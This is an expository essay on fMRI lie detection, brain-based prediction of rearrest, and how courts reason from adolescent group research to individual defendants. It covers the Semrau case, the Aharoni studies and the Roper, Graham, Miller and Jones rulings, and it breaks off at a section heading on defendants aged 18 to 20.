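In the studies by Laken and his colleagues, participants typically pretended to steal a ring or a watch and then answered questions about it in the scanner. They usually received a sum such as $50 if the researchers failed to detect the lie. The analysis subtracts brain activity during truthful answers from activity during lies. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2013), in *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, write that this subtraction usually shows extra activity in frontal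 and parietal regions, while the reverse subtraction shows little or none. Most neuroscientists infer that lying takes more effort than telling the truth, perhaps because the liar has to suppress the true answer and invent a plausible alternative.

Laken's group reported accuracies between 86% and 97% for individuals, but Laken conceded under cross-examination that accuracy had fallen to 71% in a 2009 study involving a mock sabotage. Another study had reported that accuracy fell by almost 25 percentage points when people became tired. Pham cited a count of thirteen fMRI lie detection studies between 2001 and 2008, with 5 to 31 participants each. Only three of them tried to distinguish lies from truthful answers within individuals, and the rest reported only group averages.

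The results also depended on the kind of lie. In *Lying about the Valence of Affective Pictures* (2010), Lee, Lee and colleagues told 13 men to lie about whether pictures were pleasant or unpleasant, and found that the activity associated with lying varied with the picture's emotional content. In *The Neural Correlates of Identity Faking and Concealment* (2012), Ding, Du and colleagues asked people either to conceal their own names or to pretend to have another. Concealment produced more activity than faking did in the right insula and both inferior frontal gyri, while faking produced more in other areas, including the right superior frontal gyrus. A detector trained on one kind of lie may therefore miss another. Semrau's alleged lie, about a complicated billing practice he had defended for years, was unlike any of these, and Laken said there was no research on such long-term lies.

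Researchers use meta-analyses to look for regions that recur despite these differences. Meier, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, pooled 45 fMRI studies and found seven regions that were more active during deception than honesty: the insula, medial frontal gyrus and supramarginal gyrus on both sides of the brain, and the left superior frontal gyrus. Earlier meta-analyses had found overlapping sets of regions, so there does seem to be a repeatable difference in brain activity between the average lie and the average truthful answer in these experiments.

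But these regions are not specific to lying. An earlier meta-analysis by Christ and colleagues identified thirteen peaks of activity and linked ten of them to working memory, inhibition or task switching, which honest people use too. Semrau had to read long questions full of billing codes and dates, work out what they meant and remember events from years before. Any of this could have produced activity that resembled lying. Poldrack described the same selectivity problem for Broca's area, and it also affects the three regions Laken relied on. One of them was in the anterior cingulate, which was also part of the dispute over pain.

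Meier and colleagues also classified at least 26 of their 45 studies as using instructed lies. In some of the others, participants didn't lie at all. In one, they evaluated other people's lies, and in another, they used cards to test conditional statements. The pooled result therefore partly maps brain activity during tasks that researchers associate with deception, which may differ from activity during deception itself.

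Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The role of conflict processing mechanism in deception responses*, wrote that most deception studies still relied on instructed lies. They objected that participants who follow an order and risk nothing are not doing what real deceivers do. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* similarly says that accuracy claims of 90% or more come from willing and fairly relaxed subjects. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen write that suitably trained participants have fooled an fMRI test.

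### Separating deception from selfishness

In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds by improving the validity of fMRI-based neural prediction*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested what a brain-based lie detector responds to. Participants chose whether to lie, then did a nearly identical task in which selfish choices required no lie.

Each of the 33 participants played the "sender" in a game with another person, the "receiver". On every trial, the sender saw two ways of dividing money, such as $10 for the sender and $7 for the receiver, or the reverse. The receiver chose between them without seeing the amounts, relying only on a message from the sender. In the deception task, the sender had to state which option would earn the receiver more money, so the sender had to make a false statement to direct the receiver to the option that paid the sender more. In the control task, the sender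 could say only "I prefer that you choose option A" or "I prefer that you choose option B".

The researchers told senders that receivers followed the message about 78% of the time. They also paid a bonus based on one randomly chosen trial from each task, so the choices had real consequences. Senders recommended the selfish option in 54.6% of trials when this required a lie and in 61.9% when it didn't. Some people were evidently less willing to be selfish when it meant lying.

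The researchers trained a classifier on whole-brain activity in the deception task, leaving out one participant at a time and testing it on that person. In one version, they averaged each participant's activity over all lies and over all truthful messages, and the classifier correctly told the two images apart for 26 of 33 participants (78.8%). In a harder version, the classifier scored individual trials, and its AUROC was 0.566, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

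This difference is relevant to Laken's testimony. Averaging over many answers reduces noise, so an "overall" judgement can be far more accurate than one about a single answer. But the researchers knew which messages were lies and could average them separately. An examiner testing a defendant doesn't know which answers are lies, so if the defendant lies in only a few, the average will mix them with honest ones.

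The researchers then applied the classifier, without retraining it, to the control task, which involved no lies. It distinguished selfish messages from generous ones for 23 of 33 participants (69.7%), and its AUROC on individual trials was 0.554. Neither result differed significantly from its counterpart for deception, though with so few participants, this doesn't prove that the classifier worked equally well on both tasks. But its output was significantly correlated with selfish choices in the control task, so it was responding to something other than lying. It performed at chance when used to distinguish deceptive trials from merely selfish ones.

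Senders who wanted the $10 but claimed to prefer the other option were perhaps a little insincere, so the control messages may not have been entirely free of deception. But this wouldn't explain the classifier's scores, which were higher for the selfish messages, even though those were sincere.

The classifier lacked discriminant validity, the degree to which a measure responds only to the state it is named for. Lee and colleagues compare the problem to a pregnancy test, which measures a hormone and not pregnancy itself. The test works well in the general population but poorly in a group that includes people whose diseases raise the same hormone. Similarly, a lie detector's accuracy on lies and truthful statements doesn't show how it will respond to honest statements that share other features with lies.

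In the deception task, telling the truth meant recommending the option that paid the sender less, so honesty always coincided with generosity. In court, an innocent defendant's honest denial is also the answer that serves him best. A detector that partly responds to self-interest could therefore flag innocent defendants as lying more often than its laboratory error rate would suggest.

### Removing the confounding signal

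Lee and colleagues tried four ways of correcting the classifier. These included leaving out the brain regions most closely associated with selfishness, labelling every control trial as truthful during training, and using regression to subtract the variation that the two tasks shared. The methods either barely removed the confounding signal or removed it but made the classifier considerably less accurate.

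The fourth method, which they call dual-goal tuning, worked better. The classifier has a list of weights, b, one for each small block of the brain image. The researchers calculated a second list, C, which describes how activity in each block varied with selfish choices in the control task. They then subtracted from b the part that pointed in the same direction as C:

new b = b − k × [(C · b) ÷ (C · C)] × C

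The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. k sets the strength of the correction. When k is 1, the new score has no linear relationship with choices in the control data used for the correction. The researchers still had to test whether this held for people left out of that data.

The correction nearly eliminated the correlation with selfish choices on individual control trials, which went from 0.084 to −0.007, while the AUROC for deception fell only from 0.566 to 0.560. The corrected classifier could also distinguish lies from merely selfish messages, with an AUROC of 0.533, which was significantly better than chance and better than any of the other methods.

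After the correction, activity in the left occipital pole, a visual region, no longer predicted deception. Its earlier predictive power had apparently come entirely from signals that the two tasks shared. Other regions, including the superior frontal gyrus and the upper part of the anterior cingulate, still carried some information about deception. So a region that doesn't respond selectively to deception may still contain a more specific signal.

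This is good evidence that brain activity contains something related to lying beyond selfishness, but the signal is far too weak to judge a single answer. If the scores for lies and selfish messages follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.533 means their averages differ by only about 0.12 standard deviations. The correction also removes only what the control task captured. Fear of prison or the effort of recalling old events would need separate control tasks, and it is hard to see how an examiner could build one for a defendant's account of his own past.

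### The case for admitting imperfect evidence

Some writers argue that scientific and legal standards should differ, a position that Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen associate with the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. A scientist can wait for better data, but a jury has to reach a verdict with the evidence it has. Jurors who don't hear about a scan will still judge whether the defendant is lying. Studies find that most people can tell a stranger's lies from true statements only about 54% of the time, and that police officers, lawyers and psychiatrists do no better.

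A test that correctly classified about 71% of liars and about 71% of truthful people would have a Bayes factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.2 for a person who was right 54% of the time. Neither is strong evidence, but evidence doesn't have to be strong to be relevant, and the Supreme Court has described cross-examination as the usual way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". Semrau's lawyers also relied on an earlier case in which the Sixth Circuit admitted DNA tests when they were new and said that a test didn't need to be absolutely certain.

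The argument is stronger when the defendant offers the evidence. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a result far too weak to convict someone might reasonably contribute to an acquittal. Excluding it could send an innocent person to prison because the only available evidence of their honesty didn't meet the standards of a scientific journal.

However, the comparison with unaided human judgement is somewhat misleading. In the studies behind the 54% figure, people judge statements by strangers. Semrau's jury sat through a twelve-day trial and heard, for instance, that his companies went back to billing the circled code four days after he received a grand jury subpoena. That may be better evidence of his intent than his manner on the witness stand. The 71% figure was also measured in a laboratory, and the argument works only if the accuracy holds for people like Semrau.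 A weak test would still be useful if jurors knew how weak it was, but in this case even the expert misinterpreted his own error rate.

In a footnote to the Sixth Circuit's opinion, Stranch wrote that the technology might one day become reliable and accepted enough for a judge to admit evidence from it. Twelve years later, Opancina, Sebek and Janjic (2024), in *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, still concluded that no method of detecting withheld information had proved reliable. But they supported further work on fMRI, citing a study in which experts using it were 24% more likely than polygraph experts to discover information that participants were concealing. That study tested whether people recognised something, a narrower question than whether Semrau honestly believed he was using the right billing code.

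## Brain activity and rearrest: from a group difference to one offender

Brain activity can help predict behaviour even if nobody knows which mental state it reflects. A parole board doesn't need to know what a prisoner was thinking in the scanner if the scan is a good guide to whether he will offend again. Reverse inference is therefore less of a problem here than in Semrau's case. The harder question is whether a difference between groups of offenders can support a prediction about one of them.

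Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues made the best-known attempt at such a prediction in *Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (2013). They scanned 96 men in two New Mexico prisons and followed them for up to four years after release. Men with less activity in one brain region were more likely to be rearrested.

### The task and the follow-up

The men, aged 20 to 52, lay in a mobile scanner and watched letters appear for a quarter of a second each. In this go/no-go task, they had to press a button as quickly as possible for an X but not for a K. Because 84% of the letters were Xs, pressing became a habit, and the men wrongly pressed for about 25% of the Ks on average.

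The researchers measured activity in part of the anterior cingulate, the region at the centre of the dispute over pain. They chose the exact spot using scans of 102 non-offenders, so they could not pick whichever spot best predicted rearrest. Each man's score was the activity there during his wrong presses minus the activity during his correct ones. Earlier research had linked the region with noticing mistakes and adjusting behaviour, so a weak response might indicate poor impulse control.

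A background-check company then searched for new arrests, and the researchers did not count minor parole and probation violations. The follow-up lasted 34.5 months on average, and about 53% of the men were rearrested. The rate was 60% among men whose cingulate activity was below the median and 46% among those above it. Men in the low-activity half went 25 months on average before a new arrest, compared with 32 months in the other half.

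The researchers had followed some men for longer than others, so they used a method called Cox regression, which models the rate of new arrests at each point in time:

rate at time t = baseline rate at time t × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a fact about the man, such as his age, and each b is a weight estimated from the data. Each one-unit increase in x multiplies the arrest rate by e^b, which is called the hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 0.5 means the rate halves.

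The fullest model contained seven factors besides cingulate activity: age at release, alcohol abuse, drug abuse, the rate of wrong presses, two scores from a standard psychopathy checklist and the interaction between those scores.

| Outcome | Other factors in the model | Hazard ratio for cingulate activity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any felony | None | 0.72 | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| Any felony | Seven | 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.76 |
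| Non-violent felony | Seven | 0.41 | 0.26 to 0.67 |

Activity in a control region, which the task does not normally engage, did not predict rearrest. Only nine men were rearrested for violent offences, too few to analyse separately.

The evidence that the cingulate signal reflects impulse control was weaker. The signal accounted for only about 4% of the variation in wrong presses after adjusting for age, and the rate of wrong presses did not predict rearrest. This weakness matters if someone wants to tell a court that the scan shows a man is impulsive, though not for forecasting.

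### How well the result sorts individuals

According to the paper's abstract, the odds of rearrest were approximately double for an offender with low activity, after allowing for the other risk factors. That sounds more useful than 60% against 46%, but it describes the same men. Suppose a parole board had used the median as its threshold and predicted rearrest for everyone below it. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

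| | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low activity | 29 | 19 |
| High activity | 22 | 26 |

The rule would have flagged 57% of the men who were rearrested (its sensitivity) and cleared 58% of the others (its specificity). It would have classified 55 of the 96 men correctly, compared with 51 for a board that predicted rearrest for everyone. Low activity has a Bayes factor of about 1.3, lower than the 2.3 Poldrack calculated for Broca's area and language.

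A threshold at the median discards information, and a board would also know the man's age and record. Aharoni's group published a second analysis in 2014 with a smaller model, which combined cingulate activity with age at release, the two psychopathy scores and their interaction. In *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, a 2021 dissertation that Aharoni supervised, Allen reports that this model had a "positive predictive accuracy" of more than 75%, compared with 68% without the brain measure. Allen defines this figure as the chance of telling apart two men, one who will reoffend and one who won't, so it is an AUROC and not a positive predictive value, despite its name. A board that read it as "three out of four men we flag will reoffend" would make the same kind of mistake as Laken did with his 6%.

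The researchers also calculated these figures from the same data they used to fit the model. Fitting adjusts the model's weights to suit the sample, including its chance peculiarities, so the model usually predicts less accurately for other people. This problem is more likely when there are few events to learn from, and only about 50 men in this sample were rearrested.

In *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, Poldrack (2013) tested for this problem using the data Aharoni and colleagues had released. He reproduced their main result, then split the men into ten groups and tested the model on each group after fitting it on the other nine. He did this 100 times with different splits.

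Poldrack measured the errors with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a new arrest, 0 for none). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. A model that gave every man the same forecast scored 0.214. Adding cingulate activity lowered the score to 0.207, and adding age as well lowered it to 0.203. Poldrack concluded that the scan carried some information about rearrest, but the improvement was "exceedingly small". When a reader asked about the 2014 analysis, he replied that it didn't settle the matter because it hadn't tested predictions on new data either.

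### Tests on other people

Splitting one sample into parts shows whether a model works for similar men from the same prisons. Testing whether it works elsewhere requires new people, and several later papers that seem to confirm the result don't test it on any. Steele, Claus and colleagues (2015), in *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest*, added electrical recordings from the scalp, but their subjects were 45 of the original 96 men. Allen gives their best model's accuracy as 83%, while *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (2026) gives 78%. Neither figure measures the model's accuracy on other people. In another chapter of the dissertation, Allen used scans of 442 inmates to choose new brain regions, but again tested whether they predicted rearrest in the original group.

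The dissertation also tests the original cingulate region in a new sample of 290 men and 248 women. In the men, cingulate activity had no significant association with felony, non-violent or violent rearrest within four years. These analyses included between 183 and 213 men, about twice as many as the original study, and used one-tailed tests, which make an effect in the expected direction easier to detect. Age and psychopathy scores did predict felony rearrest in these men, so the follow-up data were good enough to reveal some relationships. Allen describes the results as "modest support" for the theory, partly because of a marginal association with violent rearrest over a longer period, but they look more like a failed replication of Aharoni and colleagues' original claim about men.

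Allen, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women*, followed the 248 women for almost seven years on average and counted 79 non-violent felony rearrests. Higher cingulate activity predicted more of these arrests, the opposite of the 2013 finding. Each extra unit of activity went with an arrest rate about 1.4 times as high, with a 95% interval from 1.06 to 1.84. A parole board that used the 2013 finding to choose which half of these women to release would have chosen the half more likely to be rearrested for these crimes.

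Allen and colleagues looked for an explanation. Women are more likely than men to feel anxious in a scanner, and anxiety can activate the cingulate, but activity in their sample was unrelated to measures of anxiety. Traits of borderline personality disorder were associated with higher activity, but they couldn't explain the link with rearrest on their own.

Adding the brain measure raised the AUROC for non-violent rearrest from 0.683 to 0.701. If you compared 100 pairs of women, each with one who would be rearrested and one who wouldn't, the scan would help you rank about two more pairs correctly. Even this gain may be optimistic, because the researchers fitted new weights to the women's data, as they had to if the effect was to change direction. They call the analysis an "out-of-sample extension", and the brain region and the other risk factors did come from earlier work.

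A 2021 study of 127 young men by a Dutch-led group, Zijlmans and others, did not find the original relationship between error-related activity and rearrest. Allen and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that younger people may have less of this activity, which could hide any differences between those who reoffend and those who don't. That is possible, but it would further limit whom the 2013 result applies to.

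The 2026 paper on forensic mental healthcare still reports higher accuracies. It puts current risk tools at 65% to 75% and says that brain measures can raise accuracy to as much as 82%. One study in this literature, which used blood flow in the resting brain, had only 44 offenders. Poldrack, Monahan and colleagues reviewed the field in 2018 in *Predicting Violent Behavior*, and Allen cites them among those who called for replication and tests on new samples. By that standard, the evidence for predicting rearrest from the cingulate is weak, and weaker for men now than in 2013.

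### A real difference with a large overlap

Even if every replication had succeeded and the group difference were beyond doubt, the prediction for one man could still be poor. In the earlier example, two groups' averages on a brain measure are half a standard deviation apart. If the lower-scoring group is the men who will reoffend, the two bell curves overlap by about 80%, and a board that sets its threshold halfway between the averages classifies 60% of each group correctly.

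The AUROC depends only on the distance d between the averages, measured in standard deviations:

AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. When d = 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.354), or about 0.64, as in the earlier example. The formula does not include the number of people in the study.

| Men in each group | Difference ÷ its standard error | AUROC | Correct at the halfway threshold |
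|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 35 | 0.64 | 60% |

The second column determines whether the result counts as statistically significant. The result passes the usual test with 50 men per group and passes it by a wide margin with 1,000, but the board's predictions are no better with the larger groups.

A board worried about keeping harmless men in prison might choose a stricter threshold that flags only 5% of those who won't reoffend, but it would then catch about 13% of those who will. A threshold halfway between the two groups' averages would classify 90% of each group correctly only if the averages were about 2.6 standard deviations apart. The sensitivity and specificity implied by Aharoni's median split correspond to a gap of a little under 0.4 standard deviations, though this ignores differences in how long the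 researchers followed each man.

Weak measures can predict well when combined. Thirteen unrelated measures, each with a distance of 0.5, would together give a distance of 1.8 and an AUROC of 0.90. This is the best argument for adding brain scans to existing risk tools. Aharoni and colleagues make a version of it: they doubted that brain measures alone would ever beat existing tools, but thought that combining the two might improve prediction. In practice, risk factors overlap, so each new one adds less than this calculation assumes, and the small gain in the women's AUROC suggests how much less.

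### Whether a second scan would give the same score

The comparison so far has assumed that a man's score stays the same over time. Aharoni and colleagues wrote that researchers would have to demonstrate test-retest reliability before anyone could be confident in the result, and they offered bootstrapping as evidence of it. They drew men at random from their sample, allowing repeats, and refitted the model 9,999 times. The association with cingulate activity remained, so it didn't depend on a few unusual men. But each man's score came from one scanning session, so bootstrapping can't show test-retest reliability, which depends on what he would have scored in another session, such as a month later.

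Researchers usually measure test-retest reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. It is 1 if everyone gets the same score each time and 0 if the differences between people are all noise. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* reports that a 2020 meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues found an average of 0.397 across 90 studies of brain activity during tasks. By common guidelines, anything below 0.4 is poor and 0.75 or above is excellent.

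If that average applied to the cingulate score, and scores followed a bell curve, only about 63% of men would fall on the same side of the median in two scans, compared with 50% by guessing. The other 37% would switch between "high risk" and "low risk" even though nothing about them had changed.

The reliability of the particular task matters. *The YOUth cohort study* tested adults twice on a task that also required them to hold back a response. Their behaviour had a reliability of 0.85, but their brain activity had average reliabilities of only 0.44 and 0.52 in the two comparisons. If the go/no-go task is similar, it is a little surprising that brain activity predicted rearrest in the 2013 study when behaviour, the more reliable measure, did not.

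Part of the problem is that a task can be good for finding a brain region but bad for comparing people. If a task activates the cingulate strongly in everybody, the group map will be clear, but scores will vary little between people. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind* cites several studies in which strong average activation did not produce reliable differences between people. Subtracting one condition from another also combines the noise of both, and the wrong-press condition is especially noisy because it has so few presses. The men in the 2013 study probably made about 20 wrong presses each, judging from the task's design and error rate, and the women in the later study averaged 8.45.

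Longer scans may not fix this. *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* reports that Elliott and colleagues found that reliability did not depend significantly on the type of task, its length or the time between scans. Other researchers hope to design better tasks or find regions with more stable activity.

Noise also makes real differences look smaller, so brain measures could be more informative than they appear. If the reliability is 0.4 and the observed distance between two groups is 0.5, the distance between their stable scores would be about 0.8. A researcher who could average many scans of each man might then raise the AUROC from 0.64 to about 0.71, but the groups would still overlap by more than two-thirds.

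### Differences among people and changes within one person

A relationship that holds across people need not hold within any of them. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study that followed 30 people individually and found that the link between mood and cortisol varied greatly from person to person.

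In a 2018 paper, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus used six datasets with repeated measurements to compare relationships across people with relationships within individuals. *Person, Population, Mechanism* reports that they found up to four times as much variance within individuals as between them. Fear and avoidance were always positively correlated across people, but within individuals the correlation was absent for one subgroup and negative for a few people, who were more likely to approach something when they feared it.

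The psychologist Peter Molenaar has argued that researchers can generalize freely from groups to individuals only when a process is ergodic, a term from physics. Roughly, this means that the process is the same in everyone and doesn't change over time, so observing one person for long enough would give the same statistics as measuring many people once. Processes that change as people learn, age or respond to treatment don't meet this condition.

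This objection weakens some uses of the rearrest study but not others. Aharoni and colleagues suggested that treatments which change cingulate activity might reduce reoffending. A comparison between men can't establish this, because it is a claim about what happens within a man when his activity changes. A probation officer who rescanned a man every year and treated a drop as a warning would also need evidence about changes within a person. But a forecast at the time of release compares men with one another, so researchers can test it directly with the same comparison in new samples. If low-activity men in those samples had more arrests, the forecast would be valid even if raising a man's activity didn't make him less likely to reoffend.

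### What a group rate means for one man

Police either arrest a man or they don't, so it can seem odd to tell a parole board that he has a 60% risk. Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke objected to such statements in 2007. They took two widely used tools for predicting violence, which assign people to groups with known reoffending rates, and calculated margins of error. For a group, they used a standard formula for the uncertainty in a percentage. For an individual, they used the same formula but set the sample size to one. Applied to the two halves of Aharoni's sample, their method gives the following results:

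| | Low activity | High activity |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rearrest rate | 60% | 46% |
| 95% interval for the group of 48 | 46% to 73% | 33% to 60% |
| 95% interval with a sample size of one | 8% to 96% | 5% to 94% |

The intervals in the bottom row are so wide that they are almost the same for both groups. Hart and his colleagues concluded from similar figures that the tools' estimates were virtually meaningless for individuals.

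Peter Imrey, the biostatistician who challenged Laken's error rate at the Semrau hearing, and the statistician Philip Dawid published a reply in 2015. They argued that the calculation was a mistake and should play no part in debates about risk assessment. A margin of error describes how far an estimated rate may be from the true rate because the sample was limited. The 60% came from 48 men, so the right sample size is 48. It couldn't have come from a sample of one, because one man's rate would be either 0% or 100%.

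The formula also gives absurd results as evidence accumulates. If researchers followed 48,000 low-activity men and again found a rate of 60%, the group's margin of error would shrink to less than half a percentage point either way, but the "individual" interval would still run from 8% to 96%. It would stay that wide even if researchers knew the group's rate exactly. So Imrey and Dawid seem clearly right about the mathematics.

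But the objection has a more reasonable worry behind it. In a group of 100 men with a 60% rearrest rate, each man might have a 60% chance of rearrest, or 60 might be certain to be rearrested and 40 certain not to be, for reasons nobody has measured. Both groups would produce about 60 rearrests, so following each man once could not distinguish them. In the mixed group, 60% would be a poor description of every member. The wide intervals don't measure this problem, since they would be identical in both cases.

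In practice, the board should find out more about the man. Age alone makes a large difference. Allen cites a US study in which 67.6% of offenders released at 21 or younger had a new arrest within eight years, compared with 13.4% of those released at 65 or older. A board that knew a man was 66 would be wrong to use the rate for all ages. But he also has a particular criminal record, family and health, and each added fact puts him in a smaller group whose rate is harder to estimate. No group is uniquely correct for him, though some ways of using what the board knows are better than others.

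Supporters of actuarial methods, which base predictions on measured rates in groups, add that the board has to make a decision with or without those rates. If it ignores them, it will probably rely on a psychologist's impression, which is also based on experience with other people but has no record of how often it was wrong. Allen cites research in which predictions from clinical interviews were little better than chance, while the best accuracies of commonly used structured tools ranged from 63% to 74%. Doctors and insurers use group rates for the same reason. A surgeon can't know whether a particular patient will survive an operation, but the patient would still want to know whether 1% or 30% of patients die.

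This reply seems right, but it only justifies using the best available rate, which may still be a poor guide. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* distinguishes calibration (whether predicted risks match the rates that occur) from discrimination (whether people who reoffend get higher scores than people who don't). A tool that assigned a 53% risk to every man in Aharoni's sample would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. Hart and his colleagues were wrong to treat a group rate as meaningless for one man, but the rate may not help the board tell him apart from anyone else.

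If the board could release only half of the 96 men, choosing them at random would lead to about 25 or 26 rearrests among those released, and choosing the high-activity half would lead to about 22. Over thousands of decisions, that reduction could be worthwhile. But 19 of the 48 men kept in prison would have had no new arrest if released. These figures also depend on the 2013 result holding for new prisoners, which the later data on men do not support.

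How much error is acceptable depends on what the board does with the prediction. A man wrongly refused parole may lose years, far more than he would lose by taking a course in impulse control he didn't need. Aharoni and colleagues did not claim that their result was suitable for judging individuals, and wrote that any such use would depend on its sensitivity and specificity in large random samples, on the legal standard of proof and on offenders' rights. They thought brain measures might be most likely to be admitted in decisions with a low standard of proof, such as who gets access to treatment.

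## Adolescent brain evidence in court: a class and a defendant

A group finding may justify a rule for everyone in the group even if it is of little use to a parole board judging one man. In 2005 the US Supreme Court used research on adolescents this way when it barred the death penalty for anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime, partly because adolescents are less mature than adults on average. The same research can't establish whether a particular 17-year-old is immature.

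### Two kinds of expert evidence

Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, propose that courts distinguish framework evidence, which concerns the general finding, from diagnostic evidence, which concerns the particular case. One of their examples is a lawsuit by a 38-year-old woman with breast cancer whose doctor had not recommended a mammogram. A framework expert would testify that, according to research, the best age for a mammogram is between 40 and 50. A diagnostic expert who had seen hundreds of patients would testify that her doctor should have recommended one at 35.

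Diagnostic evidence depends on framework evidence. An expert couldn't testify that a defendant's crime was an instance of adolescent immaturity if nobody had shown that adolescents are less mature than adults. But the framework evidence can be solid even if no expert has a valid way of applying it to the defendant. Faigman and colleagues argue that the usual tests of admissibility, which kept Semrau's scans from the jury, therefore mean different things for the two kinds of evidence.

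| Test | Framework evidence | Diagnostic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Whether the research carries over to the people and circumstances in the case | Whether the expert's ordinary work answers the question the law asks |
| Qualifications | Knowledge of the research | Skill and experience in examining individuals |
| Testability | Whether researchers have tested the finding, preferably by several methods | Whether experts find out later if their opinions were right |
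| Error rate | How large and how certain the group difference is | How often the expert or instrument misjudges individuals |
| Helpfulness | Whether it teaches jurors something they don't know | Whether it adds anything once jurors know the general finding |

Even a good doctor's expertise can fail to fit the question in a court case. An emergency doctor who treats chest pain diagnoses heart disease in order to treat it, and usually isn't trained to determine whether a particular drug caused it. A lawsuit against the drug's manufacturer may depend entirely on whether the drug was the cause.

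Testability is often the hardest requirement for a diagnostic expert to meet. Fingerprint examiners can take proficiency tests with known answers, but a psychiatrist who testifies that a defendant was insane can't check that opinion, because the verdict is the only standard of legal insanity. An expert who calls an offender dangerous may never discover a mistake if the court then locks the offender up. In such cases, Faigman and colleagues suggest asking whether the expert followed a procedure that knowledgeable people in the field accept.

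They illustrate error in framework evidence with a study in which 16-year-olds averaged 2.77 and adults 3.1 on a 5-point scale of socially responsible judgement. A court should ask whether chance could explain the gap and whether the gap is large enough to matter. A diagnostic expert would also have to show how often judging one person by such a score would be wrong, since groups with different averages can overlap heavily, as in the rearrest study.

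### The rule for everyone under 18

Christopher Simmons committed murder at 17, and a Missouri judge sentenced him to death. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), ruled that the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before age 18. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that juveniles generally differ from adults in three ways: they are more often immature and reckless, more vulnerable to pressure from others, and less fixed in character. He supported these claims with psychological and sociological work and what "any parent knows", and did not cite brain scans.

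Kennedy acknowledged that some people under 18 are more mature than some adults will ever be. Missouri argued that jurors should therefore consider youth case by case, but Kennedy thought the brutality of a murder was too likely to overpower evidence of immaturity. At trial, the prosecutor had told the jury that Simmons's youth made the case against him worse.

Kennedy also wrote that it is "difficult even for expert psychologists" to distinguish a juvenile whose crime reflects passing immaturity from the rare one whose crime reflects "irreparable corruption". He noted that psychiatrists' rules forbade diagnosing antisocial personality disorder in anyone under 18. His argument depends on this diagnostic problem as well as the group difference, because if experts could reliably identify the mature 17-year-olds, the average for their age would be a poor reason to spare them.

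After Simmons was convicted, his new lawyers argued that he was "very immature" and "very impulsive", and called psychologists who had evaluated him to testify, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's account. But the justices didn't have to decide whether this was true of him, because their rule applied to everyone under 18.

In her dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that adolescents as a class are less mature and less culpable than adults. She objected that this doesn't show that every 17-year-old murderer is too immature to deserve death, and that nobody had shown that juries can't judge a defendant's maturity. She was right that an average can't establish a fact about every member of a class. But Kennedy's rule can be justified without such a fact if executing an immature defendant is a much worse mistake than sentencing a mature one to life in prison. Research can help estimate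 how often each mistake would happen, but not how bad each one is.

### Life sentences and the individual question

Terrance Graham was 16 when he took part in an armed burglary. The U.S. Supreme Court used his case, *Graham v. Florida* (2010), to ban life without parole for juveniles who had not committed homicide. Justice Kennedy wrote that such a sentence requires a judgement that the juvenile is incorrigible, and that "the characteristics of juveniles make that judgment questionable" (quoted in Campaign for the Fair Sentencing of Youth, *Graham v. Florida and Sullivan v. Florida (2010)*). Even if some of these offenders deserved the sentence, he doubted that courts could accurately distinguish them from the many who could change.

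A low base rate makes this problem worse. If, say, one juvenile offender in twenty were incorrigible, and judges correctly classified 80% of the incorrigible offenders and 80% of the rest, only about 17% of those they called incorrigible would actually be incorrigible.

In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court banned mandatory life without parole for juveniles who had killed. The Court compared the sentence to the death penalty, for which its earlier decisions required sentencers to be able to consider a defendant's youth. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion cited research suggesting that juveniles are less culpable and more likely to reform as their brains develop. Judges could still choose to impose the sentence, though Kagan expected this to be uncommon.

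The decision therefore left judges to draw a distinction that Kennedy had thought difficult even for psychologists. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience pointed out in its *G2i Knowledge Brief* (2017) that no neuroscience research could help them. There is no "neural signature for maturity", and no single psychological test directly shows how mature an individual is.

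In *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016), the Court seemed to demand even more. Flaherty (2026), in *Between Juveniles and Adults*, reads the decision as allowing life without parole only for juveniles "incapable of rehabilitation". Taken strictly, this would require a diagnosis that holds for the rest of a teenager's life. But in *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the case of a 15-year-old who killed his grandfather, the Court ruled 6–3 that a judge doesn't have to find a juvenile permanently incorrigible before imposing the sentence. The judge only has to be able to consider the defendant's youth and choose a lesser punishment.

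After *Jones*, no expert has to certify that a juvenile can't change, so there is one less reason to ask for an opinion that nobody can support. But it is hard to justify imprisoning a teenager until he dies without some belief about whether he will change. Because judges don't have to state that belief, they can rely on it without producing evidence for it.

### Defendants aged 18 to 20

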